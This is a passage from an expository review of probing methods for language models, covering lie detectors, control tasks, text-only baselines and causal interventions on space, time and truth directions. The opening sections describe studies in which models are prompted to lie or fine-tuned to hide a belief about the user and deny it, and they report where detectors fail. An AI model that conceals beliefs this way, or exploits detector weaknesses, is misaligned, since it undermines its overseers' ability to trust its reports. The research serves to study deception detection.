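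Other probes are meant to detect the intention to deceive. Researchers pair the same statement with an instruction to be honest or to be deceptive, and train the probe only on the words before the statement is complete, such as "The blue whale is the", which are not yet true or false. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 of these probes on Gemma 2 9B with different instructions, facts, layers and tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts only 2.5%. They conclude that the probes capture deceptive intent. The probes may also capture the wording of the instructions, since that is what differs between the two classes.

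When a model plays a character, it is unclear whether the model's beliefs or the character's should count. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin, Bürger and colleagues, 2026) uses 8,916 answers from three models, half of them given as characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. It defines a lie as an answer that contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant. Many of eight earlier probes failed to flag the characters' falsehoods, particularly when true and false answers followed the same character prompt, so that the prompt gave no clue to which answers were false.

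To find out what the probes were detecting, von Klinski and colleagues built three datasets in which truth runs against another property:

- For likelihood, earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the false answer becomes the more probable one.
- For a character's belief, the prompt gives the character a private false belief, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, without telling the model to express it.
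- For compliance, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choice is between "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it.

All eight probes failed at least one of these tests. The two critics' worry from 2023 proved right in practice, though their list had not included two of the three properties, likelihood and compliance. But the group also trained a new linear probe on elementary facts, adding answers that conflict with instructions. This probe passed all three tests and did best overall on the role-play data, which supports the defenders' view that better training data can remove one confound after another. However, the same researchers chose the confounds and designed the probe. They also kept only questions that the assistant answers correctly, so their data can't separate truth from the assistant's belief.

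### Testing detectors on models with known beliefs

Testing a lie detector requires cases in which the model believes the opposite of what it says. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute found little evidence of such beliefs in seven families of models that earlier researchers had trained to deceive. A model trained to claim that the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might have learned the phrase as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues therefore built two new sets of tests.

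In the first, researchers prompted 31 open models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, to answer trivia questions honestly or to lie. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They compared four detectors. One was an Apollo probe, the kind Natarajan and colleagues studied. Another was a new probe that reads the activation when the model answers "did you lie?" The third used the probabilities of yes and no answers to unrelated questions, and the fourth was another language model that read the tested model's written reasoning. All four did better on more capable models.

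For the second set, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 versions of two Qwen models, each with a hidden behaviour that it denies when asked. Some versions, for example, treat the user as a woman but deny having any information about the user's gender. The hidden belief appears in the model's written reasoning, and the researchers checked that it also affects unfamiliar tasks. A model that believes the user is a woman should use the feminine "allée" when asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French. The versions with a gender belief applied it in 60% of these tasks for Qwen 3.5 and 78% for Qwen 3.6.

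The table gives median balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rates for lies and for honest answers, which is 0.5 by chance.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

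The two probes ranked trained lies above honest answers fairly often, with an AUROC of 0.75, but their cutoffs did not suit the new data. A better cutoff would recover part of the loss if it could be found without labelled lies from the same model.

The drop also has more than one cause. Cooney and colleagues prompted the original Qwen models to hide a belief about the user's gender. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions did poorly on this sort of lie whether it came from fine-tuning or a prompt. The "did you lie?" probe still had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 with the prompted models, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its decline.

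The detector that read the models' reasoning reached 0.82 on trained lies, but the comparison favours it because the researchers had kept only cases in which that reasoning showed the model's belief. Any test of this kind has a similar bias, because researchers must establish the model's belief by some other method before they can label an answer as a lie. They can therefore test detectors only on lies that are already detectable in another way.

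## How much of a probe's score can be had from the text alone?

Activations retain much of the input's wording, so a probe can sometimes predict a label without using anything the model has learned. It may memorise which words go with which labels, or pick up regularities in the wording, such as spellings common in one region's place names. Researchers estimate how much these shortcuts contribute by training comparison probes on random labels, on the plain text, or on simple word statistics.

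### Random labels for every word

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) examined probes for parts of speech in ELMo, a 2018 language model. Most English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe could score well by identifying each word and giving its usual label.

To measure how well a probe can do this, they built a *control task*. They assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 real tags at random, in proportion to how common each tag is, and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. "Dog" might be tagged as a preposition in every sentence. No rule of English predicts these tags, so a probe can succeed only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

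| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Replacing the linear probe with the large network added 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 on the random ones, so the extra capacity mostly went into memorising. The network also often mislabelled "Systems" in a company's name as a plural proper noun, which the linear probe seldom did. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the network itself combined separate signals for plurals and proper nouns.

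Selectivity can also change how we compare layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but it was less selective on the first (26.0) than on the second (31.4). The probe may be more accurate on the first layer only because individual words are easier to recognise there.

The test works for parts of speech because the same words appear in training and test sentences, but almost every entry in the world dataset is a different name. If we gave each name a random location, the probe could memorise the training names, but that would not help it with the test names. The control score would be about zero, so the selectivity of the Llama-2 70B probe would be close to its R-squared. The map therefore passes this test easily, but so would a probe that reads only country membership.

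To control for that shortcut, we could pick a random location for each country and assign it to every place in that country. In the six-city example, we could put both Norwegian cities at −20 degrees and both Kenyan ones at 70. A probe that uses only country membership would fit this false map just as well as the true one.

More recent studies adapt the control to the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore made control probes by shuffling the labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama-3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen2.5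 7B. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) probed Pythia for statistics about pairs of tokens and, as a control, gave each pair its own random value.

A high control score is harder to interpret than a low one. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel and colleagues objected that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in a control task. This makes the control task unnaturally easy, and the best way to do it is pure memorisation.

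*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own method scored 74.48% on random tags. By this measure it would be the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a probe learns random labels without any help from the activations. An activation that makes the word easy to recognise will help with random tags too.

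Subtracting a baseline's score from a probe's score can also mislead. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) give the example of an activation that contains the part of speech only for ambiguous words. A probe on it would do worse than a probe on fixed word vectors, because most words are unambiguous, even though the activation contains exactly what the word vectors lack. Hewitt and colleagues therefore train one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline and activation together, and subtract the first score from the second. In RoBERTa, plain subtraction suggested that later layers lose information about parts of speech. Conditional probing showed that the lost information is mainly what can be learned from the word itself, and that information from context persists into much later layers.

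### A floor and a ceiling

Garg combines a baseline with an upper limit. The *floor* is the score from a limited description of the input, which the researcher chooses in advance to suit the question. The *ceiling* is the best possible score from the full input. The distance between them is the *headroom*, and the normalised score is the share of it that the probe covers:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

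Garg tested the idea on small transformers for which the floor and ceiling were known exactly. The models received the results of several simulated studies, with the sampling variance of each, and had to estimate the studies' shared effect. The right weight for each study also depends on how much the true effects vary between studies, which the models had to infer from the results. A probe for the total weight had an R-squared of 0.64 on familiar data and 0.40 on data with larger sampling variances. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The normalised score was 0.78 on the familiar data and 0.82 on the new data, so the new data contained less information and the model extracted about the same share of it.

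For published probes on place names, Garg's floor uses only spelling. It counts every run of two to four characters, so "Fenway" contributes "Fe", "Fen", "Fenw", "en" and so on. Garg fitted linear and nonlinear predictors to these counts, using the original training places, and picked one on a validation set. For world places the floor is 0.61. With a ceiling of 1, the score for Llama-2 70B is

$$U = \frac{0.911 - 0.61}{1 - 0.61} = 0.77$$

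The table gives the normalised scores for all six datasets, with the floors and their 95% confidence intervals.

| Dataset | Normalised score, Llama-2 7B | Normalised score, Llama-2 70B | Spelling floor | Interval for the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.59 to 0.62 |
| US places | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.44 to 0.48 |
| New York City places | −0.17 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.29 to 0.37 |
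| Historical figures | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.59 to 0.62 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.05 to 0.28 |
| News headlines | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.43 to 0.47 |

Spelling alone gives a rough world map, presumably because it reveals the language of a name and often the type of place. The many British railway stations in the data must help. But probing the language model closes most of the remaining gap to a perfect score, for both the world and the United States.

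In New York, the 70B model's R-squared of 0.36 is inside the floor's confidence interval, and the 7B model's 0.22 is below it. Place names there often contain a borough or a number, from which an n-gram predictor can learn roughly where a place is. The 70B model's lead over the 7B model had been the main hint that large models might develop maps of single cities. Garg points out that the larger model may just make better use of the same clues in the names.

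A probe on a model's activations could do worse than an n-gram predictor that uses the letters of the name, because the activation of the last token may not preserve all the spelling. The 7B model's activations could still contain information about New York that the letters don't. Testing this would require giving a predictor both the letters and the activations, as in conditional probing. Garg made that comparison for the simulated studies and for a model of the board game Othello, but not for New York.

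The results for dates depend heavily on how the original researchers split the data. Songs, films and books have the lowest text-only floor, perhaps because no creator appears in both the training and test sets. As a result, their normalised score for the 70B model is higher than that of world places, although their raw R-squared is lower. A historical figure's name is a much better clue to their period, so the floor is higher, and the 7B model covers less than half the headroom above it.

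Garg's paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and its normalised scores for language models are approximate. The ceiling of 1 is an assumption, and it is clearly too high for headlines because no reader could date them all exactly. If the best possible R-squared for headlines were 0.85, the 70B model's normalised score would be 0.74 instead of 0.54. The floors may be too low, because a better predictor might get more information from the spelling, which would lower the normalised scores. The New York result is more robust because it depends only on the floor and the raw scores.

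### Wording and truth

For Marks and Tegmark's true and false statements, Garg used counts of words, word pairs and runs of characters. The text-only floor was close to chance (0.5) for most datasets, including 0.46 for statements about cities and 0.53 for those about companies, which suggests that Marks and Tegmark balanced the data carefully. The Spanish translations were slightly easier to classify from wording, at 0.65.

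For the number comparisons, though, a classifier using only the wording correctly labelled 99% of the "larger" sentences and 97% of the "smaller" ones. There are 1,980 "larger" sentences, which is also the number of ordered pairs that the 45 numbers can form. If the sentences are those pairs, one containing "larger than ninety" is true only 9% of the time. Similar clues from the other number words are enough to classify almost all the rest. A probe's success at separating true from false within either dataset is therefore no evidence that the model represents truth.

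The transfer results hold up much better. Garg trained the wording predictor on the same source data as the original mass-mean probes and tested it on the same targets.

| Training data | Test data | Wording floor | Llama-2 13B probe | Llama-2 70B probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both number comparisons | Spanish translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities and their negations | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
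| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger" | "Smaller" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

From numbers to translations, the probes cover 94% of the headroom. The floors in the last two rows are below chance because the wording clues reverse. A wording predictor that associates "than ninety" with falsehood gets almost every "smaller" sentence wrong, and the 13B probe does nearly as badly. Garg doesn't calculate normalised scores for these cases.

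But the wording floor is easy to beat on transfer. A predictor trained on sentences about sixty-two and ninety-one has never seen "nariz" or "giraffe", so it could hardly do better than chance. The comparison shows that the probes did not simply carry over words from the training sentences, but it doesn't rule out a shared property such as how probable the sentence is, which correlates closely with truth in the translations. A harder floor would use the model's own probabilities, or word vectors that already place "nariz" near "nose".

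The same method shows that the text alone could account for nearly all of another well-known result. Chen and colleagues reported in 2024 that probes could read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat's activations, with accuracies of 94% to 98%. Garg's wording floors for the same conversations are 92% to 98%. Language models wrote these conversations while playing users with a given attribute, so the text contained clues to that attribute by design. The chat model may still represent its users' attributes, but this dataset can't show that it does.

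### What word associations contain

Garg's floor uses no information about the world except the training labels. A language model also learns from a large amount of text, and some of its advantage over the floor could come from simple associations between words. Louwerse and Zwaan had already drawn rough maps from word counts in newspapers. Fixed word vectors, which summarise such counts over billions of words, can be compared directly with modern probes.

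For places, the averaged word vectors in Barenholtz's study scored slightly below Garg's spelling floor, partly because the average of "Washington" and "County" can't indicate which of the 31 counties is meant. Barenholtz therefore also tested Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article one fixed vector without running its name through a network. The vector is fitted to predict the words around links to the article and the articles linked with it.

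The table compares these vectors with two language models on the places and people that have an article vector. For places, it gives R-squared for latitude and longitude.

| Representation | Places, R-squared | Places, median error | Year of death, R-squared | Year of death, median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors, averaged over the name | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
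| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

With the article vectors as the floor, Llama-2 7B's normalised score would be about 0.5 for places. For the year of death, the model would score barely above the floor, and Barenholtz found no reliable difference between the two R-squared scores.

For places, though, Pythia matches the article vectors on R-squared with a median error only half as large. R-squared depends on squared errors, so a few places put on the wrong continent can offset many accurate predictions. Pythia's predictions are typically closer than those from the article vectors, but more of them are badly wrong.

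The comparison also favours the article vectors, as Barenholtz acknowledges. They start with the correct article, whereas a language model has to determine what "Fenway Park" refers to from the name. They also come from Wikipedia, the source of the places and people in the test. They cover 89% of the places but only 63% of the historical figures. They show that fixed associations *can* hold this much information about place and date once something has identified the place or person.

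To see what a probe might be using, Barenholtz looked for common words whose vectors are unusually similar to those of place names in one part of the world. Names of eastern places were more similar to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", western ones to "ucla" and "purdue", and southern ones to "mozambican" and "dengue". Similarity to a single word correlated with latitude or longitude at up to 0.45, even though none of these words is a coordinate.

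Much of what a probe reads in Llama-2 seems to overlap with such associations. Barenholtz removed from the activations everything that a linear function of the word vectors could predict. This removed at most a third of the variance, but R-squared for places fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39. Removing the same amount of variance in random directions made almost no difference. But both the word vectors and the activations encode which country a place is in, and this may account for most of the overlap.

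Two results suggest that the language models contain more than the word vectors do. The vectors at Llama-2's input, averaged over all the tokens in a name, reach only 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, so its layers must add a good deal. When Barenholtz left out whole periods of history, R-squared was negative for all the fixed vectors but 0.11 for Pythia and 0.19 for Llama-2. The language models' timeline therefore extends to missing periods a little better, though their scores are still low. Every method failed for missing continents.

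### Why word counts contain a map

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, offer a mathematical explanation. Let $P_i$ be the frequency of word $i$, and $P_{ij}$ the frequency with which words $i$ and $j$ occur close together. The association between them is roughly

$$M_{ij} \approx \log \frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}$$

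which is positive if the words occur together more often than chance and negative if they do so less often. Methods such as Word2Vec in effect choose vectors whose dot products approximate this table of associations.

Suppose that each season has an association of 2 with itself, 0 with the seasons next to it and −2 with the opposite one. In the order winter, spring, summer, autumn, the table is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & -2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 & 0 & -2 \\ -2 & 0 & 2 & 0 \\ 0 & -2 & 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

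The vectors (√2, 0), (0, √2), (−√2, 0) and (0, −√2) reproduce all sixteen numbers exactly. The seasons lie around a circle in calendar order, although the table contains only associations between pairs.

The important property of the table is that an association depends only on the distance between two seasons, and not on which seasons they are. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry. They show that the months have it approximately in Wikipedia, and prove that it leads to vectors made of sine and cosine waves. For historical years, which don't wrap around, the amplitude of a wave with frequency $k$ is

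$$a = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1 + \sigma^2 k^2}}$$

where $\sigma$ measures how slowly the association fades as years get further apart. Slow waves have the largest amplitudes, so they dominate the first few principal components. A linear probe can recover the year by adding up waves, and each faster wave makes the result more precise.

This would explain why Gurnee and Tegmark could draw their maps from relatively few components, and why the timeline Modell found is curved. It also predicts that maps need more components than timelines. In the idealised case, halving the squared error takes twice as many components for a timeline and four times as many for a map.

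The predicted shapes closely match both word vectors and the activations of language models for months and years. For the 48 contiguous US states, a calculation based only on the distances between them gives patterns similar to those in the models. Unlike the places in the world dataset, the states share a language and a government. Two towns on either side of a national border may share far fewer contexts than two towns the same distance apart within one country. The theory therefore explains a smooth map better than it explains the strong sorting by country that Barenholtz found.

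The circle of months can form without sentences that mention two months together. Karkada and colleagues erased all the associations between months from the Wikipedia table, and the months still formed a circle in the right order. Other words carry the same information, since "ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August". A handful of strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order, while number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. If geography works the same way, a model could place Memphis near Nashville without ever reading a sentence that mentions both.

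### Evidence against a map, or an account of its origin?

Barenholtz and Karkada use similar facts for different purposes. Barenholtz argues that if a probe can recover places and dates from fixed word associations, a high score can't show that a language model has gone beyond such associations. Karkada and colleagues want to explain why models contain these maps and timelines. They treat the structure as real and suggest that models acquire "a form of perceptual grounding" from text alone.

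These positions are compatible. Barenholtz explicitly does not claim that language models lack internal models of the world, and explaining how a map arises from word counts is no reason to deny that it is a map. For example, a table of driving distances between cities is enough to reconstruct their relative positions, and a map drawn from it would be as good as a surveyor's, as far as the distances allow.

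People write about neighbouring places in similar ways because the places are neighbours, so the statistics of text already reflect geography. We should expect a network trained to predict text to pick up this structure. This weakens the contrast that Gurnee and Tegmark drew between superficial statistics and a model of the world, because a probe's success is poor evidence for choosing between them.

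Someone could memorise every number in the distance chart and still be unable to use it to say which of two cities lies further west. Fixed word vectors are similarly limited, because they are a table of numbers and perform no computation on the places they describe. A language model does compute, so it could use a latitude or a date to produce its answer. Evidence that it does so would go beyond what a word-vector baseline can match.

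## Does the model use what the probe reads?

A network can carry information that it never uses. Training rewards performance on a task, so information that doesn't hurt performance can stay in the activations. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this by training networks on a task where one property of the text could not affect the answer, then detecting that property with a probe.

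The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. From a public collection of 392,702 sentence pairs, they kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Distinguishing past from present does not help a network trained only on these pairs. They trained a second network on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses, then probed both networks with new sentences in either tense. For one type of recurrent network, the probe identified the tense 82.8% of the time after past-tense training and 82.9% after mixed-tense training, compared with 50% by chance.

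Most of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which already reflected a large amount of other text. When the networks started with random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell to about 63%, again with almost no difference between the two training sets. In another test, the network had to classify whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and Ravichander and colleagues inserted a "c" into half of the strings at random. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance, although the task didn't require that information. Smaller networks kept less of it.

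These networks are older than transformers and had one narrow task. A language model has to predict all sorts of text, and a town's latitude will help with some of it, such as a sentence about the climate. So we can't assume that latitude is useless to Llama-2. But the experiment does show that a high probe score isn't enough to conclude that a model uses the information, so evidence of use has to come from changing the activations.

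### Erasing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed removing a property from the activations and checking whether the model gets worse at its own task. They studied BERT, which predicts words in a sentence from the words on both sides. To remove a property, they fitted a linear classifier for it with weights $w$ and deleted the part of each activation that lies along $w$:

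$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

A new classifier can usually find the property again along some other direction, so they repeated the step until a linear classifier did no better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered activations to BERT's word-prediction layer.

Deleting directions also destroys other information, so a control experiment deleted the same number of random directions. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

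| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word accuracy before | After erasing the property | After deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 585 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Grammatical role | 76.0 | 738 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

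A probe could find the ends of phrases quite well, yet erasing that information did not make BERT any worse at predicting words. Erasing coarse parts of speech lowered its accuracy by 32 points, far more than the random control did. The comparison with the control is not very informative for grammatical roles, because erasing them deletes 738 of the 768 dimensions, and deleting any 738 ruins the predictions. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much erasing a property hurt word prediction. Six is a small sample for a correlation, but the result for phrase ends is enough to show that a probe can read a property that the model doesn't need for predicting words.

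In this experiment, BERT's input included the words it was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues masked those words, so that BERT had to predict them from context, erasing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, compared with 57.3% for the random control. A property can therefore be useless for one task and slightly useful for another. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and merely keep the information afterwards, so if erasing it from one layer has no effect, BERT may still use it in another.

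### Neurons that respond to place and date

Gurnee and Tegmark looked for evidence of use inside the MLP blocks, each of which contains thousands of neurons. A neuron multiplies the residual stream by its input weights to determine how active it is, then adds its output weights to the stream in proportion to that activity. The input weights are a direction, like a probe's weights, but they are learned from text rather than from a table of coordinates.

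They compared these weights with the directions of their probes and picked out the most similar neurons. Some were fairly good probes themselves. One neuron in layer 19 of Llama-2 7B had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. Gurnee and Tegmark call such neurons "very strong evidence" that the model has learned and makes use of space and time. These neurons are good evidence that parts of the model respond to information along similar directions, but a neuron can respond to the date and still have little influence on the output.

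To measure that influence, they prompted the model with a work and its creator followed by "was written in 19", so the next token had to supply the decade. They held the neuron at one value on every token, repeated this for a range of values, and recorded the probabilities of the five most likely tokens. In all three examples (a song, a film and a book), changing this one neuron was enough to change the predicted decade. They did the same with nine other neurons in the layer for comparison.

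The test used only three prompts, and neurons that respond to other kinds of number would have been a harder comparison than the first nine in the layer. The result also concerns one neuron, whereas the probe's direction combines information from the whole residual stream. It shows that the model can turn a signal about time into a decade, but not how much of the 0.788 R-squared for these works comes from signals the model uses this way.

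Gurnee and Tegmark also set single neurons to zero while running the model on Wikipedia articles. For each neuron, they listed the ten places in the text where the model's loss on the next token rose most. For one space neuron, all ten were about climate, and most were codes from the Köppen classification, such as "Aw" for tropical savanna. The largest increase was 2.1, so the probability of the correct token fell to about an eighth of its former value. For another space neuron, the correct token was "Europe" in five of the ten, as in a sentence about Mount Etna being one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe.

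These lists show that the model uses the neurons for text about places, but not that it uses latitude or longitude. A neuron for Europe fits the objection that the probe may be adding up membership in regions, and one for tropical climates may follow rainfall as much as position. For the time neuron from the decade experiment, most of the ten tokens were parts of song or album titles and only two completed a year, so switching it off mattered most in a setting quite different from the one in which Gurnee and Tegmark had tested it. Any neuron also has ten contexts where switching it off matters most, and the lists include neither ordinary neurons for comparison nor the average effect over all text.

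### Moving a city

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, intervened on the coordinates themselves. They worked with GPT-Neo and DeBERTa, two models with fewer than two billion parameters. After fitting a probe for latitude and longitude, they adjusted a city's activation $h$ step by step so that the probe's prediction moved closer to the true position:

$$h_{t+1} = h_t - \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_t}$$

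where $L$ is the probe's error. Adding the gradient instead of subtracting it moves the prediction away from the true position.

They first trained a classifier to name the country from the model's last layer. Moving GPT-Neo's activations towards the true coordinates made the classifier more accurate, moving them away made it less accurate, and random changes had no effect. They also moved the activations for Tokyo towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires. The classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, though not by enough to change its answer. This result is more specific than a change in accuracy because the scores shifted towards countries near the new coordinates and away from those near the old ones. However, the classifier is itself a probe, so the experiment shows that the edited information survives to the last layer, where a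 new classifier can find it, but not whether the model uses it to produce text.

Chen and colleagues had GPT-Neo complete sentences of the form "Paris is located in the country of" and edited the layer 12 activations at the last token of the city's name. Moving the activations closer to the true coordinates raised the model's accuracy by 0.0018, or about two cities in a thousand. Moving them away reduced accuracy to almost zero.

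Better coordinates along the probe's direction may do little to help GPT-Neo name a country. This is more likely than Chen and colleagues' explanation that the model was already close to its best performance. Accuracy seems to have fallen by about 0.50 when they moved the activations away. If it ended near zero, the unedited model had named the right country only about half the time, so it had plenty of room to improve.

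The collapse in the other direction is also weak evidence, because the two edits can differ greatly in size. Suppose the probe is linear, the loss is the squared error, and each step changes the error by a tenth. After 80 steps towards the true position, an error of 5 degrees has shrunk to almost nothing. After 80 steps away from it, the error has grown by a factor of $1.1^{80}$, or about 2,000, and the probe puts the city about 10,000 degrees from its true position. The error grows more slowly with other losses, but nothing keeps the activation close to values that the model normally produces. Changes that large could ruin the output in many other directions too, and Chen and colleagues report no test with random changes of equal size for this task.

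### Changing a birth year

*Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) has better evidence that a model uses a numeric direction. In their main experiments, Heinzerling and Inui asked Llama-2 13B questions such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" and took the activation at the last token of the name. They used the model's own answers as labels, correct or not, so the directions they found follow those answers rather than the values in a database.

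To find the directions, they used partial least squares, a kind of regression that looks for the few directions along which the activations vary most closely with the answers. Seven directions together predicted birth year with an R-squared of 0.91. Across properties and models, two to six directions generally contained 95% of the information the method could find.

They then added multiples of a single direction to the activations of 100 people or places not used in fitting, and recorded the model's new answers. Without an edit, the model correctly gives Popper's birth year as 1902. Increasingly large steps one way along the direction changed the answer to 1929, 1957, 1964, 1968 and finally 2012. Steps the opposite way moved it back as far as 1880.

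To check whether the answers moved steadily, Heinzerling and Inui computed the rank correlation between the size of the edit and the answer. It averaged 0.84 for birth years, 0.88 for elevation, 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude. A property that the regression predicted well could still be hard to edit, and the reverse. Elevation had the lowest R-squared, at 0.43, but was among the easiest to edit, while longitude had an R-squared of at least 0.79 and was the hardest. Some of the difficulty with longitude may come from the jump between 180 degrees east and 180 degrees west.

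The edits also changed answers to other questions. Steps along the birth-year direction changed the model's answers about the year of death, with a correlation of 0.68. A model that represents people coherently should change both, since death can't precede birth, but the edits also affected properties with no such connection. In Llama-2 13B, the average correlation was 0.85 for the property that Heinzerling and Inui meant to change and 0.58 for the others. In the 7B model, the gap was smaller, with correlations of 0.65 and 0.53.

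They suggest that some of these directions encode small and large numbers in general, and that the model turns the result into a year, a height or a population depending on the question. Their population edits for Zittau, a German town, support this. A small step changed the model's answer from 40,000 to 10 million, and larger steps changed it to 1.3 billion and 7.5 billion, the populations of China and the world.

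For the original maps and timelines, Gurnee and Tegmark usually gave the model a bare name. Here the question comes before the name, so the model may already be preparing a number when it reaches "Popper". The edits show that Llama-2 13B uses the direction when answering a question about dates, but not that it uses a stored timeline whenever somebody mentions Popper.

### Making false statements count as true

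For truth, Marks and Tegmark ran the intervention on a topic the probes had not seen in training. The prompt contained two Spanish–English translations, one labelled FALSE and the other TRUE, followed by an unlabelled third. When the third translation was false, they added the direction of a truth probe from their transfer tests to the activations at the end of that statement, in the group that patching had identified as important. If the model represents truth along that direction, it should then label the false translation TRUE. For true translations, they subtracted the direction.

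They measured the result by the difference between the probabilities of the two labels, $P(\text{TRUE}) - P(\text{FALSE})$. Let $D^-$ be its average for false statements, $D^+$ its average for true ones, and $D^-_*$ its average for false ones after the intervention. The *normalised indirect effect* is

$$\mathrm{NIE} = \frac{D^-_* - D^-}{D^+ - D^-}$$

The effect is 0 if the intervention does nothing and 1 if it makes the model label false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones. Suppose the difference is −0.6 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, and the intervention raises the difference for false statements to 0.59. The effect is then 1.19/1.4, or 0.85. The formula for the change from true to false is the same with plus and minus swapped.

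The first number in each cell below is the effect for false to true, and the second is for true to false.

| Training data | 13B, logistic regression | 13B, mass-mean | 70B, logistic regression | 70B, mass-mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.77 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.99 | 0.58 / 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.33 / 0.52 | 0.85 / 0.97 | 0.61 / 1.00 | 0.81 / 0.95 |
| "Larger" | 0.28 / 0.27 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.61 / 0.96 | 0.67 / 1.01 |
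| "Larger" and "smaller" | 0.07 / 0.13 | 0.26 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 1.02 | 0.66 / 1.03 |
| Probable and improbable text | 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.70 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.46 | 0.68 / 0.27 |

A direction fitted to sentences about cities almost completely reverses the 13B model's labels for Spanish translations. None of the space and time interventions has such a clear result on data so different from the training data. The mass-mean direction beats logistic regression in 14 of the 16 comparisons between truth probes, although the two classify the translations about equally well. The gap is much smaller in the 70B model.

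The gap may partly reflect the size of the push. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that, according to its own probe, adding it turns the average false training statement into the average true one. For the mass-mean probe, that is the whole difference between the averages, $\Delta = \mu^+ - \mu^-$. For logistic regression with weights $w$, it is

$$\theta = \frac{w \cdot \Delta}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

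and its length is $\lVert \Delta \rVert$ times the cosine of the angle between $w$ and $\Delta$. It can never be longer than $\Delta$, and if the two directions are far apart it is much shorter. In the earlier example with famous and obscure cities, the mass-mean push is (2, 0), with length 2, and the one from logistic regression is (1, −1), with length 1.4. Pushes of equal length would be a fairer test of which direction the model uses.

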